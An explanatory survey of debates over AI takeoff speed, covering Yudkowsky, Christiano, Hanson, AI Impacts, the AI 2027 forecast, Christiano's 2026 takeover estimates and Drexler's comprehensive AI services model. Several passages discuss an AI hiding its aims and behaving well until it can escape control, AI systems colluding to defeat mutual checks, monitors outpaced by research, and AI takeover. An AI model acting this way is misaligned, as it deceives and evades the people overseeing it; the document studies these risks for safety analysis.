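Yudkowsky's best-known evidence for a rapid rise comes from biology. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, and the two lineages separated only several million years ago. Yet only humans have built cities and rockets. Yudkowsky argued that if evolution, which searches slowly and without foresight, could cross this gap with such modest changes, improvements in intelligence can't become sharply harder to find near the human level. He also argued that the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny on a scale that includes chimpanzees. A steadily improving AI system might therefore look stupid for a long time and then quickly pass through the whole human range.

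Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in their environment, where skill at science or toolmaking hardly mattered. Once evolution began to select for language, tools and the passing on of knowledge, many easy improvements were available, and these abilities improved quickly. AI developers aim for useful abilities from the beginning, so they should find the easy improvements early and build systems that are nearly as good as people before they build systems that are better.

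AI Impacts makes the same argument and infers that selection for human-like success could have produced animals like humans but somewhat less capable, with chimpanzee-sized brains. It also doubts that individual intelligence explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Language lets people share inventions, so a human group may be vastly superior to a chimpanzee group even if each human is only moderately more intelligent. AI systems already learn from knowledge humans have shared, so they wouldn't necessarily repeat this jump.

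Christiano's reply depends on developers targeting the abilities that matter. They train and test AI on tasks they can score, and an ability crucial to research could still appear late and suddenly if those tasks don't cover it. The biological comparison therefore shows that modest changes can produce a large gain, but it's poor evidence about how likely that is in AI.

### The 2008 debate: one project or the whole economy?

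Hanson also expected extremely rapid growth. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarizes him as expecting such growth without an intelligence explosion and with ability spread over many AI systems, and Yudkowsky as expecting an intelligence explosion, a jump in ability, and one or a few dominant systems. So the debate was largely about whether one project could outgrow everyone else combined.

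Hanson used the agricultural and industrial revolutions as models for AI. No single farm or factory took over the world in either, because ideas spread and producers traded with one another. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help it make better tools, and asked what would allow it to outgrow the world. He pointed to the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose group built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help people get better at building such tools. The tools were influential, but the group didn't take over the economy.

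Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough, because the tools helped people work but didn't change the human brains doing the inventing. An AI system that redesigned itself would change the system doing the inventing.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought it was mostly a large stock of knowledge and skills, which projects build up slowly and can trade with each other. Yudkowsky put more weight on the mind's basic design, which a small team might discover. A project that refused to trade would miss most of the world's improvements if Hanson is right, but wouldn't need them if Yudkowsky is.

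Whether AI systems can easily trade knowledge and pieces of code is still a central question, because a project's lead would shrink if they can and last longer if the systems are too different. High fixed costs also favour a few projects by keeping competitors out. But the same costs make Yudkowsky's scenario of a small team taking the lead less plausible, because the leaders would need a lot of money, chips and staff, which would make them easier for outsiders to notice. Even an intelligence explosion wouldn't settle the debate over whether one project would pull ahead, since all the leading projects could accelerate together.

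### How often technology jumps

The arguments so far are about why AI might be special. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs, to find out how often other technologies jump. The researchers looked for promising candidates, partly by asking the public for suggestions, and then chose measures they could find historical data for, so the sample isn't random.

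For each new data point, they extrapolated the previous trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years early the progress had come. Suppose a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, a hundred years of progress have happened in five, which makes a discontinuity of 95 years. They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for a departure from it to be meaningful.

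They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust. These came from ten events and affected 12 of the 38 trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, for the height of structures;
- the SS *Great Eastern*, for ship size;
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, for message speed;
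- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, for travel speed;
- the George Washington Bridge, for bridge span;
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War, for altitude;
- nuclear weapons, for explosive power by weight;
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, for the speed of delivering a weapon;
- the compound YBa2Cu3O7, for the temperature at which a material superconducts.

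The average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, or roughly a 1% chance per decade. Because the researchers had looked for jumpy trends, they treated the frequencies they found as a rough upper bound for technology in general. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of total progress in an average trend, and Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought.

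Only two of the trends involved AI. Chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and error rates in an image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012 showed no jump of ten years or more. This is weak evidence against a jump at AGI, especially because the contest had only two years of earlier data.

Jumps were also more common in trends that tracked features of products, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power by weight, but not clearly ahead in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts suggests this is because people will spend heavily to reach a large benefit if it lies just beyond some threshold, and the cost absorbs much of the gain. An AI system could therefore leap ahead on a test without suddenly becoming much more useful for the money.

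Thresholds can still produce surprises. Aeroplanes improved gradually for years, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By the time they could, in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best liners. Something similar could happen with AI if it improved steadily at research but still needed people for one last task. Research would speed up suddenly once AI could do that task too, even though each of its abilities had improved gradually.

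The study also shows that the size of a jump depends on the curve used to extrapolate past progress. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards a vertical line. An intelligence explosion would likewise not surprise somebody who had already fitted a hyperbola to AI progress. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change at the same time as a jump, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If this pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

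AI Impacts found no convincing reason to think AI is much more likely to jump than other technologies, though it considers the question open. It reached this view before finishing the historical study, when it had verified only about five jumps.

### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a fast takeoff month by month. The forecast behind it, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assumes that a "superhuman coder" exists by March 2027. This system matches the best human programmer in AI research and works 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies of it per human researcher on 5% of its compute. The forecast then estimates how long the rest of the takeoff would last if training compute stopped growing.

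| Milestone | Median date | Speed of software progress compared with humans alone | Time to the next milestone with humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researcher, with the same speed and numbers | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
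| Superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000 times | – |

The dates come from dividing the research times in the last column by a speed-up that grows between milestones. Nineteen years of human research would take about nine months at 25 times normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. The forecast gap is around four months.

The first speed-up is only fivefold because coding is only part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about a hundred times as fast, but researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. They give four possibilities for the next step. The superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher (15%). It might need new training tasks that take no more compute (25%) or substantially more (30%). Or developers might first have to solve a scientific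 problem (30%), such as how to make AI learn from much less data. Human teams would need about two years if the new tasks take no more compute, and about five years in either of the last two cases.

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, argues that a fixed supply of chips need not stop the takeoff, because better researchers can get more from the same chips. The post attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to better algorithms. But the supply of chips was growing rapidly during that period, so the figure doesn't show that algorithms would keep improving as fast with a fixed supply.

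In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By November 2027, OpenBrain has a system vastly better than any human researcher, while a competitor nine months behind doesn't yet have a superhuman coder. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes the scenario's description of that month, in which 400,000 copies work together almost as one mind. In the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the US government becomes aware of the situation in early 2027, months before the fastest progress.

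By Bostrom's definition, a takeoff of about a year is moderate rather than fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland are very uncertain about their forecast, which they say relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Their 80% range for how long the last step would take humans alone is 2.4 years to a million years, and their range for the date of superintelligence is June 2027 to beyond 2100. A later version, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original did.

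### Search, noise and physical tests

Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, questions whether intelligence alone can speed up discovery this much. He models discovery as a search through ideas, only some of which are productive. With probability β, an agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share p of the ideas is productive, the agent picks a productive one with probability β + (1 − β)p.

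Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If half the ideas are productive (p = 50%), the superintelligent agent finds the next productive idea only 1.7 times as fast. At p = 5% it is about six times as fast, and as p approaches zero the speed-up approaches a factor of nine, the ratio of the two β values. High intelligence therefore gives a large speed-up only when few ideas are productive, and it doesn't change how long each test takes.

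He then simulated agents that test ideas one at a time, with some discoveries unlocking others. A digital test takes one unit of time. Each average below comes from 100 runs.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no added useless ideas | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge available, many useless ideas | 98 | 13 | 7.5 times |
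| Digital research | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital research with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical research, with tests 100 times as long | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical research with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Useless ideas raise the speed-up in the second row mainly by slowing the ordinary agent. In physical research, the superintelligent agent gets nearly the maximum speed-up but still needs 979 units. Luuk calls this the fast-takeoff dilemma because a large advantage over people doesn't imply quick results.

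The ninefold cap depends on the β chosen for the weaker agent, not on a measurement, since nobody knows which β would describe a human scientist. With a β of 0.0009, the cap would be 1,000. Each agent's β also stays fixed during a run, so no agent becomes more intelligent. Luuk argues that discoveries that unlock others represent self-improvement on a small scale, but that leaves out the theory's central claim.

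Luuk describes the fixed length of tests as his model's strongest structural assumption. A superintelligent system might design instruments that make later tests much faster, or experiments that settle many questions at once. He argues that new methods need testing too, and that running tests in parallel doesn't help when each depends on the result of the last. But he acknowledges that better instruments could shorten later tests, which his simulation leaves out.

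The speed of the physical case depends on how long each test takes. The superintelligent agent needs about as much time as ten consecutive tests, so it would finish in ten weeks if each took a week, and in ten years if each took a year. Luuk also accepts that purely digital research can avoid the physical limit. Much of the software research in *AI 2027* is digital, although experiments and training runs still take time. His argument therefore applies more strongly to what a superintelligent system could do next in fields such as drug development, where tests can take years.

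## Slow takeoff

The case for a slow takeoff mostly concerns the years before anyone builds a superintelligence, though slow physical tests would also limit what one could do afterward. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and will already have transformed the world by the time the latter arrives.

### Christiano's argument

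The argument has three premises:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it first.
2. Many people want to build it. An imperfect version of something extremely valuable is still worth a lot, so investors and rival developers won't wait for the finished one.
3. A slightly worse AI has effects that are almost as large. If the best system could make world output grow by 100% a year, its predecessor could perhaps manage 50%, and would give its owner nearly as much military power.

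The same reasoning applies to the predecessor, which must have had a slightly worse predecessor, and so on back to today's systems. Growth should therefore pass through the rates in between rather than jump from 3% to 100%.

All three premises are necessary. Without the second, developers might not build the weaker system, and without the third, it might exist but change little. Together, the premises establish only that the weaker system comes first, not whether it comes ten years or two hours earlier. Christiano's estimate that the gap between 50% and 100% growth would probably be years, not months or decades, is a separate judgement about how quickly developers improve AI.

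### What the growth rates mean

Christiano defines slow takeoff as a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. The table gives the steady growth rate that each doubling time requires.

| Doubling time | Annual growth | Output after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | 1.3 |
| 8 years | 9% | 2.4 |
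| 4 years | 19% | 5.7 |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 |

The first row is roughly the world's recent growth rate. China grew by about 10% a year in its fastest decades, and in the four-year row the whole world would grow almost twice as fast. In a slow takeoff, this stage comes before the dramatic part.

Suppose the first one-year doubling of output starts in 2040 in both scenarios. In the fast scenario, output grows by 3% a year until then. In the slow one, it doubles between 2028 and 2036 and again between 2036 and 2040. At the start of 2040, output is 1.4 times its 2028 level in the fast scenario and four times that level in the slow one. Predicting a slow takeoff therefore means predicting more change by 2040. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with a graph in which the slow curve stays above the fast one throughout.

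Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that this comparison assumes both sides agree on when superintelligence becomes reachable. People who expect a slow takeoff often expect superintelligence to take longer to reach, so the large effects they predict may come later, counting from today. Who is right depends on why takeoff is slow. If AGI is equally hard to build in both scenarios, the slow one reaches it sooner. But if takeoff is slow because AGI requires many more advances, the whole course of AI progress shifts later.

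### When the weaker AI is not built or not used

Premise 2 can fail in a field that few people care about. Yudkowsky's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, well ahead of the earlier trend. Christiano thought Yudkowsky overestimated the jump, and attributed the rapid progress to how little anyone had previously invested in Go programs. A rich company can easily leap past a small community of programmers. By this reasoning, jumps become less likely as more money and talent go into AI, though a large industry could still neglect an approach that turns out to work.

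Secrecy could keep the weaker AI out of the wider economy. A developer might reserve its best system for its own research, especially if that research is worth more than what customers would pay to use the same chips. Davidson expects AI to automate much of AI research before it automates the wider economy, which makes this more plausible. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, developers use a new system mainly to build its successor, then put ten times as much computing time into that successor. Each system has a slightly worse predecessor, but hardly anyone outside the laboratory uses it.

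Regulation can have the same effect on systems that are for sale. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time if testing and approval still took months. An AI that could drive safely would add little to output until officials allowed its cars on the road.

The weaker system may also be too unreliable to use. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes only about 8% of jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 95%. Even if developers saw steady improvement between the two, customers would see a useless product become a very good one. Customers can usually reduce this effect by starting with shorter jobs or having people check the work.

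Finally, output statistics can miss changes. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates one way this can happen, in which total output jumps late. The way economists measure output can also hide progress. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make cheaper and half on things it can't. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the same basket of goods costs 55% of what it did. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs 50%. The further price drop would reflect an enormous advance in AI, but it would barely increase how much of that basket people can buy.

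### The 2021 exchanges with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's post section by section in September 2021, and the two then debated it at length. He mostly accepted the first premise but thought it proved very little, because people can nearly always find a precursor in hindsight. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, there was a reactor that almost did. That reactor was only slightly worse technically, but it had no practical use.

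He applied the same idea to an AI system whose goal is to escape human control. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, it has good reason to behave well and wait to act until it can hide everything. A small gain in ability would then produce a complete change in behaviour, and nobody would have seen a smaller version of the attack beforehand.

Yudkowsky challenged the third premise by asking which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Amazon's success shows that one competitor can win most of a market, but not that the whole market appears suddenly. Shoppers can all choose the best shop, so a slightly worse competitor may lose nearly everything. Online shopping as a whole still grew over many years.

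The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what a whole species can do. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* reports that Christiano gives it some weight but objects that evolution wasn't selecting for the abilities that later mattered. Yudkowsky answered that evolution selected humans for tasks such as making stone tools and outwitting one another, not for nuclear engineering, yet the resulting brains could also design nuclear power stations. So some modest changes to a mind must open up many fields at once, and AI developers could find such a change before their weaker systems have time to spread through the economy.

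Yudkowsky called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance because it explains why AI might differ from evolution without showing what path AI will take. That seems fair, but a single jump in evolution, under very different conditions, doesn't show AI's path either. Christiano wasn't certain of his own side and, according to Astral Codex Ten, gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that he didn't feel he really understood the opposing view.

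They also disagreed about what the economy would look like near the end. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, world output grows by about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. He argued that many slow processes keep output on its trend, and that only an AI able to bypass them could break the trend. The Chicago reactor partly supports him. Physicists crossed a sharp threshold in 1942, but no nuclear plant supplied a public electricity grid until 1954. A sudden technical advance can have a slow economic effect, so steady growth is poor evidence that no such advance has happened.

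Christiano had also expected people to be alarmed well before the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky doubted that alarm would achieve much, and pointed to the Covid-19 pandemic, when regulators largely kept to their usual procedures despite a visible emergency.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a near-term event on which their predictions differed. They eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six very hard problems for secondary-school students. Christiano put the chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025 at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%.

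Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. The contest's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while former medallists marked OpenAI's.

The result should shift opinion only modestly. Yudkowsky had thought it about twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Someone who began with Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff would move to about one in two. Even that shift is probably too large, because each man's odds reflected his guesses about mathematics software as well as his theory of takeoff.

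Progress toward gold was also fairly gradual. About a year earlier, in 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored one point below the gold-medal threshold, although they took far longer on some problems than contestants are allowed. The bet is better evidence that Christiano underestimated the pace of AI progress than that he was wrong to expect it to be gradual.

### Christiano's forecasts in 2026

Christiano now expects much faster progress. In 2023 he gave extremely powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and warned that fully automated AI research could bring rapid change. He said six months of such research could produce more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns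 of catastrophic risks*).

He set out his reasons that November in three public lectures, which appear with an introduction in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, and in an interview, Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He was speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI. His estimates cover different events and conditions, which short summaries easily run together:

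| Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a year | Developers don't slow down | About one in three |
| AI takeover within a year | Developers may or may not slow down | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover within a year | Full speed, without precautions that slow development much | Significantly more than 10% |
| AI takeover, with no date given | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | About one in two |

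He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and that people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He saw meaningful risk within six to twelve months but thought much of the risk lay further ahead. He said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events can supply such probabilities, so his are personal judgements.

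Two recent developments had changed his mind about how fast AI could improve. One was AI's performance in mathematics and computer science. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI brought more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if AI sped up machine learning research in the same way. He acknowledged that this research is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but it also attracts more money and attention.

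The other was a report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying the data fit a rough doubling in the pace of AI progress over the past 6 to 12 months. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check most of it. The same article calls the idea that AI could overthrow a government within six months an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

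Other forecasters who take the possibility seriously differ widely on how likely it is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two of them for the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil said about 20%, and Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, said more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but thinks some people now wrongly treat it as the baseline.

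### Gradual but very fast

In his new forecast, Christiano still describes a takeoff in which AI takes over more and more of AI research, with each improvement speeding up the next. He doesn't rely on a missing insight or on a small team that surprises everyone. Zvi remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano says his most obvious past mistake was expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did.

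Progress can accelerate smoothly and still become very fast. Suppose AI now progresses at twice its old pace and that the pace keeps doubling every six months. The next year would then bring a little over four years of progress at the old pace, and the year after that about 17. If the pace doubled every twelve months instead, those two years would bring roughly three and six. Neither trend produces in its first year the ten years of progress that Christiano considers possible in a single year. For that to happen, the feedback loop would have to tighten further as AI takes over the remaining research.

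The economic half of Christiano's 2018 view fits the new forecast less well. Suppose superintelligence arrives in November 2027, after three years in which world output grew by 3% a year. Output would have to grow by about 83% in the final year to double over the four years before that date. In the scenario to which Christiano gives a one-in-three chance, superintelligence would therefore almost certainly arrive before the economic transformation that weaker AI was supposed to cause.

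Such a world could still pass his doubling test. If people and AI systems needed several years to build factories and robots, output might double over four years after superintelligence arrived and only later double in one. But it would pass for a different reason than he gave in 2018, when he expected very powerful AI to transform the economy before superintelligence arrived. Economic growth would stay near its trend until very late, which is more like Yudkowsky's scenario, even though the technology improved step by step.

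The interview with Patel also covered why AI revenue growth was slowing when AI progress had reportedly doubled its pace. Firms may need time to adopt existing AI, or the abilities improving fastest may not be the ones customers pay for. Either explanation weakens the third premise, because an AI could then be nearly as capable as its successor and still have much smaller effects.

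## Comprehensive AI services

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how abruptly AI would improve, while Eric Drexler was more interested in what form it would take. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. In his model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general ability belongs to the collection of services as a whole, even at a superintelligent level.

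### What counts as a service

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler describes a typical service as one that delivers a bounded result, with bounded resources, in a bounded time. A translation system, for example, translates a text into another language and then has no further goal.

An AI service is limited in the job it does, but its knowledge can be as broad as that job requires. Translating a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, and translating a novel requires knowledge of history and psychology. A translation system could know more about the world than any person and still do nothing but translate.

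CAIS includes both AI tools, which produce outputs for people to act on, and AI agents, which choose actions in the world to reach a goal. A self-driving car, for example, is an agent that performs a service by driving to an address the passenger chose, and it doesn't need to redesign itself to do so. Drexler considers it unnecessary to build an "AGI agent", a single system that has general ability, pursues broad goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable.

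### How services produce more services

The path to general ability starts with automating AI research. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. When Drexler was writing, programs could already search for better neural-network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define what the programs searched through. Each of these programs is a service used by a developer or another development service.

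General intelligence includes the ability to take on new kinds of task. In CAIS, the development services have this ability as a group, because they can build a new service when no existing one can do a job. A system that designs translators is separate from the translators it designs, and neither needs the other's abilities.

Development services can also improve one another. A service that invents training methods might help produce a better service for designing neural networks, which could then design a better service for inventing training methods. Drexler calls this regress "loopy, not infinite". The technology as a whole improves recursively, even though no program modifies itself.

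This arrangement is possible because AI developers can separate learning from doing. A person learns a job by doing it, and the skill stays with that person, but developers can collect experience from many copies of a system, train a new version in one place, test it, and send it to every copy. Drexler's example was Tesla, which was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. A thousand cars gather a thousand hours of driving experience in an hour, and the software in each car can stay fixed between updates.

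### A request followed through

Suppose a hospital wants to translate discharge instructions into a language that existing translators handle badly. The details below are invented, but the stages follow the development tasks that Drexler lists.

1. A conversational service asks the hospital what it needs, how much it can spend and which errors would be dangerous. It learns that a wrong dose matters far more than clumsy grammar.
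2. A second service turns the answers into a specification. The translator must make no dosage errors in 10,000 test sentences and respond within two seconds.
3. Design services propose several systems. Most reuse existing components, such as a general translator and a checker for drug names.
4. Training services build the candidates within a fixed allowance of data, chips and time.
5. Critic services, which other developers built, look for sentences that make the candidates fail. Bilingual nurses judge the difficult cases.
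6. Hospital staff compare the test results, costs and remaining risks, and choose a candidate.
7. The chosen version goes into use. A monitoring service collects corrections from staff, and the development services use them to train the next version, which has to pass the same tests.

No service has the job of improving health care in general or making itself more intelligent. The hospital sets the goal, and each service does one part of the work and then stops.

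Drexler sketches a similar process for engineering design, in which services turn a conversation into formal requirements, then generate, simulate and score designs. Human engineers already divide the work in roughly this way. He argues that an all-purpose agent would have to perform the same steps internally, where they would be harder to inspect.

### Structure without a fixed speed

The hospital's request might take a year if human engineers did most of the work, or an afternoon if AI did. Drexler makes no assumption about the pace or order in which AI takes over research tasks, and he calls automating research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He also expects ordinary dangers, such as system failures, misuse and economic disruption, to arrive sooner than people think. CAIS is therefore not a variety of slow takeoff, and the growth law behind most takeoff models applies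 to it as it does to a single agent.

He doesn't think human oversight would have to slow this process down, and distinguishes three ways people can be involved. They can participate by doing some of the research, which may cause delays. They can guide it by setting objectives and judging the results. Or they can monitor it and intervene if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the research loop, so the loop can keep running.

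Monitoring only helps if it keeps up with the research. If a research cycle takes an hour and a safety review takes a week, 168 cycles will have finished before the reviewers report on the first. Reviewers would need AI help to go faster, and good reason to trust that help.

### The safety claims and their premises

Drexler presents CAIS both as a description of how developers already work and as advice about how they should continue. His safety case consists of several separate claims, each of which depends on its own premise:

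| Claim | Premise |
|---|---|
| A superintelligent service need not seek power or protect itself | Its task has limits in scope and time, so such efforts would be a waste |
| Stronger optimisation can make a service safer | Developers count computing costs and side effects against it |
| People can control components they don't understand | Developers decide what information and resources each component gets |
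| AI systems can check one another without colluding | The systems are numerous, differ in knowledge and role, and forget earlier rounds |
| Fast research is compatible with oversight | Basic research doesn't act directly on the world |
| People can keep control of strategy | Strategic decisions rarely need superhuman speed |
| The world can prepare for dangerous agents | Very capable services come first, and people use them for defence |

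The first claim builds on two ideas from Bostrom. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal. "Instrumental convergence" means that agents with very different goals tend to have the same reasons to survive, gather resources and become more intelligent. Drexler points out that if intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve small ones, and that convergence applies only to goals about an indefinite future.

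To be small, a goal needs a limit on time and materials as well as a narrow subject. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky noting that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

The claim about optimisation relies on an analogy with vehicles. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because designing it for speed removes what speed doesn't need. In the same way, Drexler writes, optimised components of AI development systems "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This requires developers to penalise waste and side effects. Otherwise, in his example, a system with internet access that is told to maximise the money flowing into an account might bet on falling prices and then crash a power grid.

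Control over components is meant to work even if nobody can interpret their internal calculations. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it started using services for making neurotoxins, a monitor could flag this without knowing how the system arrived at that choice.

The claim about collusion matters most for superintelligent systems, because people may be unable to check their answers unaided. Drexler proposes having several systems suggest answers and others criticise them. If any one critic can expose a deception, all of the critics have to cooperate for it to succeed. Cooperation is harder when there are many critics, with different training, opposing tasks and no memory of earlier decisions.

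Even with all these measures, Drexler sees ample risks. Services could help criminals, produce seductive and addictive products, and combine into systems that behave like agents although nobody designed them to. Services would also make AGI agents easier to build, and he expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it. He hopes the world will have strong defences by then, but people would have to prepare them in time, which a very fast takeoff would make harder.

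### Three objections about competition

A firm whose AI acts immediately may beat one whose AI waits for a manager to approve its advice, so agents could replace tools. Drexler accepts this for fast tactical decisions such as launching defensive missiles or trading at high speed. He replies that quality matters more than speed in strategy, and that an AI system that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. A strategy developed slowly can still include rapid responses. The United States has spent decades planning its nuclear strategy, which provides for very swift retaliation.

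This reply works well for a handful of large decisions, but less well for a company that makes thousands of medium-sized decisions a day. Managers who approve nearly everything their AI suggests have little real authority, and a competitor can save money by dropping the approval step.

Integrated systems may also outperform modular ones. Handing work from one component to another can lose information, and a single network that learns the whole job may find methods no designer would think of. Drexler answered that general ability covers too many unrelated jobs to learn this way. He thought it implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. But knowledge gained elsewhere does help a driving system. For example, it needs to predict that a child will chase a ball, which happens more often in playgrounds than on roads.

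Large language models have weakened that answer. They learn mainly by predicting text, yet a single model can converse, translate, summarise documents and write software. As Drexler expected, knowledge from one field helps in another, but developers got this benefit without building a separate component for each field.

The third objection is that customers may want systems with the open-ended goals that Drexler's safety case excludes. Drexler replies that even very broad aims break down into bounded tasks. Curing cancer involves developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, allocating money and treating patients, and laws already require human oversight of much of this work. So medical research doesn't require an agent with an unlimited mandate. But an investor might still rather tell one system to "make money" than manage a hundred services. Drexler concedes that people may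 well build such money-maximisers and says they would present particularly difficult problems.

### Barnett's critique: one model, many tasks

Barnett raised a different problem in 2023. The 2019 report had given him the impression that developers would train a small model from scratch for each task and automate the economy one task at a time, starting with the cheapest. He acknowledged that Drexler may not have intended this. Companies now train large, general "foundation models" instead, which they can adapt to many tasks at little extra cost.

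Barnett used invented costs to show why this matters. Suppose automating each task separately costs $1 trillion. A hundred tasks would then cost $100 trillion, and companies would probably work through them slowly. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but each later one costs a thousandth as much, and all hundred together cost about $1.1 trillion. Companies might automate very little for years, then a great deal at once.

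How sudden this would be depends on how gradually models become general. Barnett guessed that a model able to automate almost everything people do might need between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training compute as one barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks. At the lower end, he expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's economic test, though not one much like Yudkowsky's scenario.

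Barnett also concluded that only a few companies could afford to train the best foundation models, so AI development would be concentrated even if thousands of firms sold services based on them. Most important AI systems would be built on a few of these models, he concluded, so a flaw in one model could spread throughout the economy. He thought the concentration might roughly compensate for this danger, because authorities can control a few developers more easily than many.

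Adapting many services from the same model also weakens Drexler's argument about collusion, because the systems that propose answers and the systems that criticise them may share blind spots or unwanted goals. Developers can still give them different instructions, information and further training, but they lose the diversity that would come automatically from building each service separately.

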